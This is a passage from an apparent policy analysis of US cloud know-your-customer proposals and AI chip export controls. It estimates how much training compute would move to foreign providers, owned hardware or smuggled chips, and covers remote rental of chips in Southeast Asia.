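The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, published its version, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, in January 2024. It combined a 2021 presidential order on foreign hackers who rent American servers with a 2023 order on AI. The 2021 order was itself a response to displacement, as hackers were abandoning their rented servers after an attack and quickly renting replacements, often from another US provider, before investigators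 could trace them.

The proposal applied well beyond AI, to any US company that rents out processing, storage or networks on which customers run their own software. Providers would collect a name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses from every new customer. They would have to verify the identity only of foreign customers and foreign owners, and would keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used.

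A provider would also have to report a foreign customer whose purchase could result in the training of a large model capable of assisting cyberattacks. The report would be due within 15 days of the transaction, or of when the provider learned about it. BIS left the technical definition of such a model to later notices, so the proposal itself set no FLOP threshold. Each report would name the customer and its ultimate owners, and give the estimated number of operations, the start and finish dates, and the chip type. It would also describe how the customer protected the finished model from theft. The definition of "knowledge" included awareness that something was highly probable, so a provider could not escape the duty by avoiding the facts.

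Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to make the same identity checks and send their training reports to the US provider, which would forward them to the government. If evidence showed that a reseller was not making the checks, the provider would have 30 days to end the relationship.

The Commerce Secretary could also impose "special measures", which would forbid or restrict accounts for a particular foreign person or for customers in a whole country. Each measure would lapse after a year unless the Secretary extended it. Companies that broke the rule would face civil or criminal penalties. A provider with a strong programme against abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks, but not from the training reports.

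The paperwork would have cost little per customer. BIS estimated that verifying a new account would take $39 of staff time and that a training report would take about 20 minutes. It put the cost to the whole industry at anywhere from about $270,000 to $172 million a year, mainly because it did not know whether the rule would affect 25 companies or 1,837. BIS got the higher number by assuming that every telecommunications reseller in the country also sells cloud services.

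### What became of the rule

President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the stated basis for the training reports, but the identity checks rested on the 2021 order, which he had signed at the end of his first term. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a more recent article from an identity-verification company, still describes the final rule as forthcoming. The proposal therefore seems to have stalled without a formal decision.

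The United States has since attached narrower conditions to the chips themselves. In January 2026 it began to consider some chip exports case by case if the exporter met security and testing conditions, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*. VOVE ID writes that these conditions include customer checks. Since 19 November 2026, a rule has required a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

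Since 2022, directions from CERT-In, the Indian government's computer emergency response team, have required cloud providers to record each customer's validated name and address, ownership, and purpose in hiring the service. The directions apply regardless of how much compute a customer uses, and they do not require providers to report training runs.

The European Union's AI Act puts the reporting duty on the developer rather than the cloud provider. A company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe must notify the European Commission if training the model takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Buying its own chips would not remove this duty, but the Commission would rely more on the company's honesty than a regulator with cloud records would.

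### What the two versions would miss

The American proposals would have covered different parts of the market.

| How the developer gets its compute | Egan and Heim's 2023 scheme | Proposed rule of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A US laboratory rents from a US cloud company | Checks above the threshold | No verification and no training report |
| A foreign developer rents from a US cloud company | Checks above the threshold | Verification, plus a report if the model meets the definition |
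| A foreign developer rents from a US company's foreign subsidiary | Unspecified | Outside the rule, unless the subsidiary resells its parent's service |
| A developer rents from a foreign cloud company | Outside the scheme | Outside the rule, unless the company resells a US service |
| A developer divides a run among providers | Visible if the providers compare records | Each provider sees only its own part |
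| A developer uses chips it owns | Outside the basic scheme | Outside the rule |

The exemption for American customers leaves the largest gap. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute, but the government would have learned nothing about their training runs from the 2024 rule. The rule also would have given the two companies no reason to switch from rented to owned hardware.

For a foreign customer, the easiest way to avoid being reported would have been to buy from a foreign subsidiary of the same cloud company. BIS excluded these subsidiaries after commenters argued that including them would exceed the 2021 order. A customer could keep its software and supplier, changing only the contract and the location of the chips. The government would then receive no report, although the American parent would still earn the revenue.

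Dividing a training run among providers costs more than using one large cluster with fast internal connections, which developers prefer. Egan and Heim suggested that providers share information to detect divided runs, but US antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors. Egan and Heim also mentioned a cryptographic method that lets two companies identify their shared customers without revealing the rest of their customer lists.

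### The cost of renting and owning 10,000 chips

Neither American proposal would have covered a developer that bought its own chips. Whether a developer would buy chips to avoid a customer check depends on how much more owning costs than renting. The comparison below uses a cluster of 10,000 H100-class chips, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in ninety days. All prices are round-number assumptions, not supplier quotes.

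| Annual cost of owning | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and network | $40,000 per chip, written off over four years with no resale value | $100 million |
| Capital | 10% a year on an average of $200 million | $20 million |
| Building and cooling | 14 megawatts of leased space at $150 per kilowatt per month | $25 million |
| Electricity | $80 per megawatt-hour, in constant use | $10 million |
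| Staff | 30 people at $300,000 each | $9 million |
| Repairs | 3% of the hardware price | $12 million |
| Total | | $176 million |

Renting the same chips for a full year costs $219 million at $2.50 per chip-hour. An owner pays most of its costs whether or not the chips are busy, while a renter can stop paying when a contract ends. On these figures, owning becomes cheaper if the developer keeps the chips busy at least 79% of the time for four years. At $4 an hour, that threshold falls to 49%, and at $2 owning is never cheaper. Rents also tend to fall as chips age, so holding the price at $2.50 for four years makes owning look better than it probably is.

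A customer check would hardly change this calculation. If it added $1 million in legal and staff costs to each ninety-day run, the effective rent would rise by about 2%, and the break-even point would fall from 79% to 78%. The rule would lead a developer to buy chips instead of renting them only if the developer expected to use them between 78% and 79% of the time.

Buying chips for a single run is much more expensive. A developer that pays on delivery, spends three months setting up the cluster and three months training, and then sells the hardware for 70% of its price would lose $120 million on the sale and spend about $46 million on everything else. Renting for the same run would cost $54 million, so *c*, the extra cost of leaving the monitored channel, is about $112 million. The owner could recover some of this by renting out idle chips, but a US company that did so would become a cloud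 provider under the 2024 proposal and have to check its own foreign customers.

The table omits the effect of delay. Egan and Heim expected training requirements to keep doubling every six to twelve months. At that pace, if training began nine months after the developer ordered the chips, a cluster large enough to match the leading models at the time of the order would be too small by a factor of 1.7 to 2.8. A developer without a suitable building might wait years for a new grid connection.

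### Who already owns their chips

Some leading developers already own their chips for reasons that have nothing to do with monitoring. Google and Meta, two of the five large American companies that hold over 70% of the world's AI compute, train leading models on their own hardware. xAI did the same before SpaceX acquired it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, around a quarter of the world total, with most of it from chips Google designed. Meta is the only one of the five that is not a major cloud company.

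A cloud rule would miss these companies from the start, but that would be a gap in coverage rather than displacement, because no activity would have moved. It also would not be displacement if a laboratory that now rents chips bought its own because it could keep them in use all year, rather than to avoid the rule.

Leasing an entire cluster falls between renting and owning. The 2024 proposal included "dedicated" servers, which a provider reserves for one customer, so it would still have covered a foreign developer with exclusive use of an American provider's cluster. If the developer had brought its own chips and leased only the building, the landlord would apparently have had nothing to report, because it would not have been supplying computing power.

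### Finding an owned cluster

Large owned clusters are hard to hide. On the assumptions above, 100,000 chips need about 140 megawatts, more than the average use of 100,000 American homes. The owner has to buy the chips from one of a few manufacturers, sign a power contract, and build substations and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Epoch AI has no legal powers, but it worked out who owns most of the world's AI compute, partly by studying the largest data centres.

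A cluster of 10,000 chips is much less conspicuous. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts, which they consider enough for a large training run. Only a minority of these sites contain AI chips, and outsiders do not know exactly how many. From above, a 14-megawatt cluster could therefore look like any of hundreds of ordinary data centres. Outside estimates are also weaker for smaller owners. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese customers together have just over 5% of the world's AI compute, but does not yet break the figure down by company.

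Sales records are more useful than satellite images at this size, because 10,000 chips would cost $400 million. Egan and Heim thought extending their checks to hardware sellers and companies' own clusters would probably need a new presidential order. The 2023 order did require owners of clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s, roughly 100,000 H100s at peak speed, to report their location and capacity. The cluster in this example is about a tenth of that size, so its owner would not have had to report it, and the requirement ended with the order.

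A cloud provider's bills show which customers used its chips and for how many hours, while even a complete sales register would show only who had the chips. The hours of use distinguish a developer that could train a large model from one that is probably doing so.

### How much training would move

The share of training that leaves monitored cloud providers depends on who the customers are. The estimate below assumes that the United States adopts a broad version of Egan and Heim's scheme, covering domestic and foreign customers of US cloud companies, and that no other country follows. Every figure is an illustrative assumption. For a run on 10,000 chips, the cheapest way to avoid the checks is to use a foreign cloud company that charges 20% more than the $54 million American price. Moving data and adapting software costs another $5 million, so the added cost of leaving, *c*, is about $16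 million.

| Customer group | Share of covered compute | Burden of monitoring per run, *m* | Share that moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratories | 90% | $1 million in paperwork | 1% (range 0% to 2%) |
| Mid-sized firms | 9.5% | $1 million for most, over $16 million for a few with valuable secrets | 10% (range 5% to 15%) |
| Sanctioned or criminal users | 0.5% | $40 million, the whole value of the run | 60% (range 40% to 80%) |

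Leading laboratories have little reason to go abroad, because their names and large orders are already public and they would have trouble finding enough chips there. The 1% allows for a few projects that a laboratory wants to keep secret from the government. Mid-sized firms vary more, since a foreign company may worry that the US government will share what it learns or later cut off the company's access.

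For sanctioned and criminal users, *m* exceeds *c*, so under the simple comparison all of them would move abroad. The estimate instead assumes that 20% stay and use a false identity, and that another 20% give up because they lack the money or cannot find a willing provider.

About 2.2% of the covered compute moves, with a range of 0.7% to 3.6%. About 96% of the compute that leaves the covered channel reappears elsewhere (a displacement ratio of 0.96). The government can still see nearly 98% of the compute it saw before. Sanctioned and criminal users account for 0.5% of the original compute but 14% of what moves.

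Hardly any of the displaced training would move to owned hardware, because renting abroad costs an extra $16 million, while buying chips for a single run costs an extra $112 million. Buying would make sense only for a developer with several years of work for the chips or a strong reason to distrust every cloud company, and a government-backed military programme might have both.

The result depends most on how easily customers can move to a foreign provider. If the scheme exempted foreign subsidiaries of US cloud companies, as the 2024 proposal did, *c* might fall to the price of a new contract. If half of the mid-sized firms then moved, the displaced share would rise from about 2% to 6%.

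### The industry's objection

Cloud companies and their allies have argued that customer checks would drive business abroad. According to BIS, some respondents to the Commerce Department's first request for comments, in 2021, warned that even the threat of special measures would send foreign customers to providers headquartered elsewhere. Others expected skilled hackers to get around identity checks. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, supported the aim of the rule but predicted that its flaws would make it ineffective.

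These objections partly conflict, because a hacker who can easily fool an American provider has no need to leave. The warning about lost business is more plausible for lawful foreign companies that fear a sudden ban. BIS responded by requiring the Secretary to consider the competitive harm to US providers before imposing a special measure. Egan and Heim accepted that a US-only scheme could weaken the US cloud industry over time. They recommended persuading allies to adopt the same checks and, as a last resort, threatening to withhold American chips.

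Foreign providers have too little capacity to absorb all the customers of American ones. According to Epoch AI's figures, the five American giants and Chinese companies together own about three-quarters of the world's AI compute. The rest is equivalent to about 5 million H100s, and some of it belongs to other American companies, such as the cloud provider CoreWeave. A customer that needs 10,000 chips would use only 0.2% of the 5 million, so limited foreign capacity would hold back a leading laboratory much more than a front company.

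Neither side has figures for customers lost to the American rule, because it never took effect. India's directions offer some evidence from another market, because they also applied to virtual private network (VPN) companies, which hide their users' identity and location. In 2022 several of these companies, including ExpressVPN and NordVPN, removed their servers from India instead of keeping the required records. ExpressVPN continued to serve Indian users from Singapore and Britain. These companies mainly sold anonymity, so the record-keeping duty threatened their whole business. Most AI developers rent from a cloud company for its chips, and would lose much less by giving their names.

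## US chip export controls, smuggling and home-made chips

The United States never adopted its cloud rule, but it has restricted sales of AI chips to China since 2022, and there is a good deal of evidence about how buyers and sellers responded. The covered channel is the legal sale of foreign chips to Chinese customers. The main uncovered channels inside China are smuggled chips and chips Chinese companies make themselves. Chinese developers also rent chips abroad.

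### Four years of changing rules

In October 2022 BIS banned sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both speed and the bandwidth of their connections to other chips. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market. They were roughly as fast as the banned A100 and H100 but had slower connections. BIS banned these chips too a year later, and Nvidia replaced them with the H20. The H20 has only about 15% of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H200, but its fast memory makes it good at running trained models.

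The table shows what each step closed and opened. The volumes, in H100-equivalents, are estimates from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy.

| Date | Step | Closed | Opened or left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on speed and connections | A100 and an AMD equivalent (63,000 sold by then) | A800 and H800 (155,000) |
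| October 2023 | Stricter limits on speed | A800 and H800 | H20 and an AMD equivalent (245,000) |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | H20 | No close legal substitute |
| July 2025 | US lifts the H20 restriction | | H20, until China restricted imports |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | | H200, with a 25% US tariff |
| November 2026 | Nvidia stops shipping the H200 | H200 | No close legal substitute |

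The first displacement was therefore legal and came from the seller. Nvidia changed its product to fit under the limit, much as some bank customers split transactions to stay below $10,000.

Since mid-2025, Beijing has done as much as Washington to block legal sales of US chips to China. H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter after the US restriction ended, according to a summary of Nvidia's earnings call by the software company VectorShift. BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". In July a US commerce official told Congress that very few H200s had arrived, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).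 James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that the first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August. Most of the chips that ByteDance and Tencent had US permission to buy had to stay outside mainland China.

Nvidia's sales to China reached $2.4 billion in its latest quarter. It then stopped shipping, AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported on 18 November. H200 sales to China are still formally permitted, but Nvidia is not shipping the chips.

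### How many chips smugglers moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of smuggling. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of the compute in China and 3% of the world's. At the top of the interval, smuggled chips would make up most of China's compute.

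Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways, from diversion (chips leaving the legitimate supply chain outside China) and from resale (chips passing to users inside China). A smuggled chip has to go through both steps, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

To estimate how much computing power was smuggled into China, Epoch AI added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had made public, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this number because some allegations may be false or exaggerated and some of the chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

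Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate, the share of smuggling that has come to light. Epoch AI assumed a median of 25% and a 90% interval from 10% to 80%, although a footnote gives the upper end as 60%. In a rough reconstruction, applying the midpoints of Epoch AI's discounts to the listed cases leaves about 150,000 H100-equivalents that probably reached China. If that is 80% of the true total, smugglers moved about 190,000; if it is 25%, about 600,000; and if it is 10%, about 1.5 million.

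No one has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its median estimate partly on research into tax evasion, where the rate is about 25%, and corporate fraud, where it is about 33%. It expected a higher rate for chip smuggling than for drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments.

For its resale-based estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handled. For 2024, it used a range of 38 to 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It assumed that reporters could find the sellers of 82% of smuggled chips, since selling banned chips is legal inside China and sellers need to attract customers. This method gave a median of 700,000 and an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

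The final estimate averages the two, with more weight on diversion. Averaging also narrows the range, so that the top is about 5.5 times the bottom, compared with nine or ten times for each estimate alone. The narrower range is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are independent. But several cases appear in both lists, and Epoch AI acknowledges that some of the chips seen on sale in China may be the same ones that prosecutors say left Supermicro, the server maker in the largest case. The published interval is therefore probably too narrow.

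### Other estimates

Two earlier estimates are lower. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated the number of chips smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk added a simulation for 2025.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) |
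| Chips, 2025 | | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 140,000, taken from CNAS | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
| H100-equivalents, total | | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

The estimates differ more in H100-equivalents than in number of chips, because they are based on different assumptions about which models were smuggled. ChinaTalk counted each chip in the CNAS estimate as one H100, although about a third were probably older, slower A100s. Epoch AI assumed that half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which is about two and a half times as fast as the H100.

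The three medians are not independent, so their closeness is less reassuring than it looks. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI based its resale estimate on the CNAS method. The medians are also sensitive to single events. News of the Supermicro case, for example, raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

Trade statistics provide a separate check. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A smuggler has reason to hide a shipment from Malaysian customs but little reason to hide it from Chinese customs. Trade with Russia showed the reverse pattern, in which exporters recorded sales that never appeared in the destination's import records.

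Epoch AI's figures imply a price of roughly $18,000 to $23,000 per H100-equivalent, so the $3.2 billion gap for one country would correspond to 140,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents, more than a fifth of the median estimate. But some of the servers may have held no banned chips, and customs offices don't always record goods that pass through a third country in the same way. The gap is good evidence of large-scale smuggling, but it doesn't show whether the total was nearer 300,000 or 1.6 million.

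### Supermicro and Megaspeed

Two cases account for about 90% of the publicly alleged volume of smuggled chips. In the larger one, the US Justice Department charged several Supermicro employees with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to an intermediary that sent them to China. Epoch AI estimates that these servers contained about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s. Prosecutors allege that most of the servers reached China, but the indictment specifies only $510 million worth that did.

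The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 would be about 111,000 H100-equivalents. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says that inspections by BIS, Malaysian officials and Nvidia found no evidence of illegal transfers. Nvidia has called the claims "debunked", according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation.

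In November 2026 the news site The Information reported that a network of companies linked to Megaspeed had helped move 240,000 banned chips into China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI*. Most were H100s and H200s, whereas Epoch AI had assumed that the missing Megaspeed chips were mostly Blackwells. If the report is right, replacing the 111,000 with its figure would raise the publicly alleged total from 282,000 to about 410,000 H100-equivalents, though some of the chips may have arrived in 2026.

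Small shipments add little to the total smuggled. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million in total, that reached China or Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. That is about half of one percent of the value alleged in the Supermicro case. Dozens of sellers operate inside China, often dealing in a few hundred chips at a time, but nearly all of their stock may come from a few large diversions, because few companies outside China can order tens of thousands of chips without attracting attention.

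This concentration should make smuggling easier to disrupt than coca growing. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, and BIS blocked Supermicro's shipments to the intermediary well before the indictment became public. Epoch AI thinks breaking up several large operations may have reduced smuggling, but nobody has published an estimate for 2026.

The likely effect of closing the two networks again depends on the detection rate. If they carried 90% of the known volume and the detection rate was 25%, closing both would remove 22% of smuggling. If the detection rate was 80%, it would remove 72%. Both figures assume that no other suppliers would replace the networks, but other suppliers existed. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, in August 2026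 in a case involving 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips.

Enforcement has also had little money. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, while BIS had a budget of $55 million a year to enforce export controls.

### Whether tighter rules increased smuggling

The export controls caused almost all of the chip smuggling, because nobody would smuggle a chip that the buyer could import legally at the normal price. It is harder to tell whether each tightening of the rules caused more smuggling.

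The October 2023 rule change probably increased chip smuggling. CNAS judged in late 2023 that smuggling was still fairly small. ChinaTalk points out that the A800 and H800, which were legal to export until the change, were barely worse than the chips they replaced. After BIS banned them, the best legal chip was far slower than the best smuggled one. By mid-2024, several newspapers had found dozens of sellers offering banned chips. The release of better chips and rising worldwide demand for AI may also have contributed, but the timing fits the rule change.

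The growth in smuggling from 2024 to 2025 is weaker evidence than it looks. By Epoch AI's median estimates, smuggled compute tripled from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents, but the number of smuggled chips rose by only 66%. The rest of the growth came from smuggling faster chips. Legal sales also grew quickly. *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) reports that Nvidia's worldwide revenue for the quarter to October 2025 was 62% higher than a year earlier. Smuggling might therefore have grown considerably that year even if the rules had not changed.

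The H20 ban is a sharper test because it began and ended within about three months. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China during that time, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. Before the ban, Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion of H20s, about 220,000 H100-equivalents, in roughly fifteen months. Legal H20 sales therefore averaged about $3.6 billion and 44,000 H100-equivalents every three months.

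If the ban had caused all of the reported smuggling, the displacement ratio would be about 1 measured by arithmetic speed but 0.28 measured in dollars. The two differ because the H20 is slow for its price. H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed but not memory, so they understate what customers lost when they could no longer buy the H20, which was designed to run models.

But the ban did not cause all of this smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips equivalent to about 52,000 H100s arrived in the last quarter of 2024, before the ban. That figure includes undetected smuggling and the newspaper's does not, so the difference between them does not measure the ban's effect. The increase in Epoch AI's 2025 estimate does not measure it either, because part of that increase comes from assuming that the biggest sellers could handle more chips during the ban.

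Epoch AI notes that grey-market demand appeared to fall after the United States lifted its ban on the H20, which is the best sign that the ban mattered. It is unclear whether demand recovered once China began blocking the chip.

According to Epoch AI, smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one case, chips that cost about $50 million sold for more than $103 million, while in another the mark-up was only 28%. A mark-up of 50% to 100% would add $200 million to $400 million to the price of the 10,000-chip cluster from the earlier cost comparison, which would normally cost $400 million. That is a high value of *c*, close to the 122% mark-up that Russia paid for strategic goods. Chinese buyers pay it because the legal alternatives are much worse.

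A premium also indicates that smugglers are not supplying all that buyers want at the normal price. The shortage may not have been severe in 2024, though. CNAS cites a Financial Times report from that September headed "Nvidia's AI Chips are Cheaper to Rent in China Than US". No public data series tracks the premium over time. If one did, a rise after the recent arrests would suggest that the arrests had cut supply, while a stable premium would suggest that other smugglers had taken over.

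### Chips made in China

By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese companies had made chips equivalent to about 904,000 H100s, roughly twice its estimate for smuggled chips. Huawei accounted for 78% of this total. The next largest makers were Alibaba's chip unit, with about 70,000 H100-equivalents, and Cambricon, with 44,000.

Huawei's output of AI chips is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) relays a report that Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion. But Nvidia will make about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so Huawei's output will be less than 4% of Nvidia's.

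Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The gap is probably wider in practice, because Huawei's software is less mature and leaves more of the chip's capacity idle. By 2025, according to CNAS, only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China had been trained on Chinese chips.

The tightest limit on Huawei's output is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and keep it supplied with data. Chinese factories make little of it. Epoch AI expects half of Huawei's 2026 chips to use slower memory instead. Of the 750,000 expected to use high-bandwidth memory, about 510,000 would rely on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled earlier or on smuggled memory. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Home-made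 chips therefore depend partly on smuggling, so smuggling and domestic production are not simply alternatives.

The US ban on selling foreign chips to China gives Chinese chipmakers customers, while the US ban on selling them advanced chipmaking equipment limits what they can produce. In the formula from the coca case, *s* is the extra supply that a higher price brings. The equipment ban keeps *s* small, because Huawei cannot buy the machines it would need to match Nvidia, however much it offers to pay.

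It is disputed how much of the growth of China's chip industry the controls caused. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that Nvidia's share of China's market for AI servers fell from about 95% in 2022 to 55% in 2025, while Chinese makers reached 41%. Mills takes this as a sign that the controls sped up the shift. But Huawei's customers did not return to Nvidia in large numbers when the US loosened its rules, largely because Beijing would not let them. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) cites the Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise, who thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own chips than depend on Nvidia's. The controls may have strengthened that preference, but China might well have protected its chipmakers without them.

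Nvidia's chief executive estimated in late 2025 that China could be worth about $50 billion a year to the company, according to VectorShift. Even if the controls caused all of the $12 billion in sales that Huawei expects in 2026, those sales would replace only about a quarter of the $50 billion.

### How much of the lost supply returned

A displacement ratio for the whole policy requires a guess at how many foreign chips China would have bought without the controls. If it would have bought 3 million H100-equivalents through 2025, or 15% of a world total of about 20 million, the controls removed 2.54 million, since legal purchases came to about 460,000. Smuggling replaced 660,000 of those, a ratio of 0.26. Across Epoch AI's interval for smuggling, the ratio ranges from 0.11 to 0.63. If the controls also caused half of China's domestic production, the central ratio rises to 0.44. That second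 ratio falls to 0.25 if China would instead have bought 5 million foreign chips. None of these figures includes chips that Chinese developers use abroad.

By this rough measure, the controls kept a large amount of computing power out of China, in line with the prediction from the coca formula. But they also made China's computing power harder for outsiders to track. ChinaTalk used company filings to estimate legal purchases at 395,000 to 570,000 H100-equivalents. For smuggled chips, the top of the best available range is more than five times the bottom, and outsiders know little about who owns the chips or what they are used to train.

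## Renting chips abroad and the US rule of November 2026

A Chinese developer that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips can rent them in another country. For example, it can sign a contract with a data centre in Malaysia, send its software and training data there over the internet, and download the finished model. The chips never enter China, so the developer doesn't have to smuggle them. This practice, known as remote access, was generally legal until November 2026.

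Renting chips abroad was legal because US export controls apply to goods that cross borders. BIS advised in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to those controls, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The controls also applied to Chinese companies buying chips abroad. A ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore needed a licence to receive an advanced chip, just as its parent in Beijing did. A Chinese company therefore had to use chips that belonged to someone else, but it could use as many as the owner would rent to it.

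The Biden administration tried to limit the supply of such chips with its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which capped imports for a large group of countries. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) puts the cap at the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s per country for 2025 to 2027. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, which had not yet been enforced.

### Training in Southeast Asia

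In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in data centres across Southeast Asia. Chinese companies typically leased data centres that non-Chinese firms owned and ran, according to the version syndicated in The Irish Times, *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Two people with direct knowledge said offshore training had risen steadily since April 2025, when the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip.

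The timing suggests displacement, but the H20 ban is probably only part of the explanation. The H20 was a poor chip for training, so losing it should have affected running models more than training them. The US also dropped the Diffusion Rule a month later, and Nvidia was shipping its much faster Blackwell chips in large quantities that year. Chinese developers would have wanted Blackwells even if they could still buy H20s. The older ban on selling China the best chips is a more convincing cause than the H20 ban in April.

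DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer at the time, trained its models in China. It had built a sizeable cluster of Nvidia chips before the export bans, so it had less need to train abroad.

Some of the rental deals are public. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Tan (2026) describes a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, that used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 Blackwell B200s through a Japanese cloud provider. At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have also sought restricted US technology through cloud services in other countries. The largest known project, a cluster for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, involves the American cloud company Oracle.

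Tencent's deal gives a rough idea of *c*, the extra cost of renting chips abroad. The price works out to $80,000 per B200. If the contract lasts two years, Tencent is paying about $4.57 an hour for each chip, or $1.83 per H100-equivalent, and a longer contract would lower the hourly price. The earlier cost comparison assumed $2.50 an hour for renting an H100 in the United States. Renting abroad therefore seems to carry no premium, whereas smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

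Smuggling continued anyway, partly because chips rented abroad cannot be used for every job. Chinese companies are not allowed to move private data out of the country, so a Chinese bank that wants to train a model on its own records has to do so in China. A military contractor might also prefer chips that a foreign owner cannot switch off.

### Why Malaysia and not Texas

Chinese companies could also have rented chips inside the United States. Tan thinks some probably do, but that most prefer other countries because US authorities have more legal and practical power to gather intelligence at home. If so, monitoring alone caused this displacement, since both options were legal and offered the same chips. But Tan has little information about rentals inside the United States and offers this motive only as the most likely explanation. Southeast Asia is also closer to China, and Chinese companies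 use data centres there to serve customers outside China.

The region had plenty of capacity to rent out. According to Tan, the large US cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity on contracts of five to seven years. Caixin Global's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that by August 2026, Chinese cloud companies and data centre operators were expanding in the same three countries.

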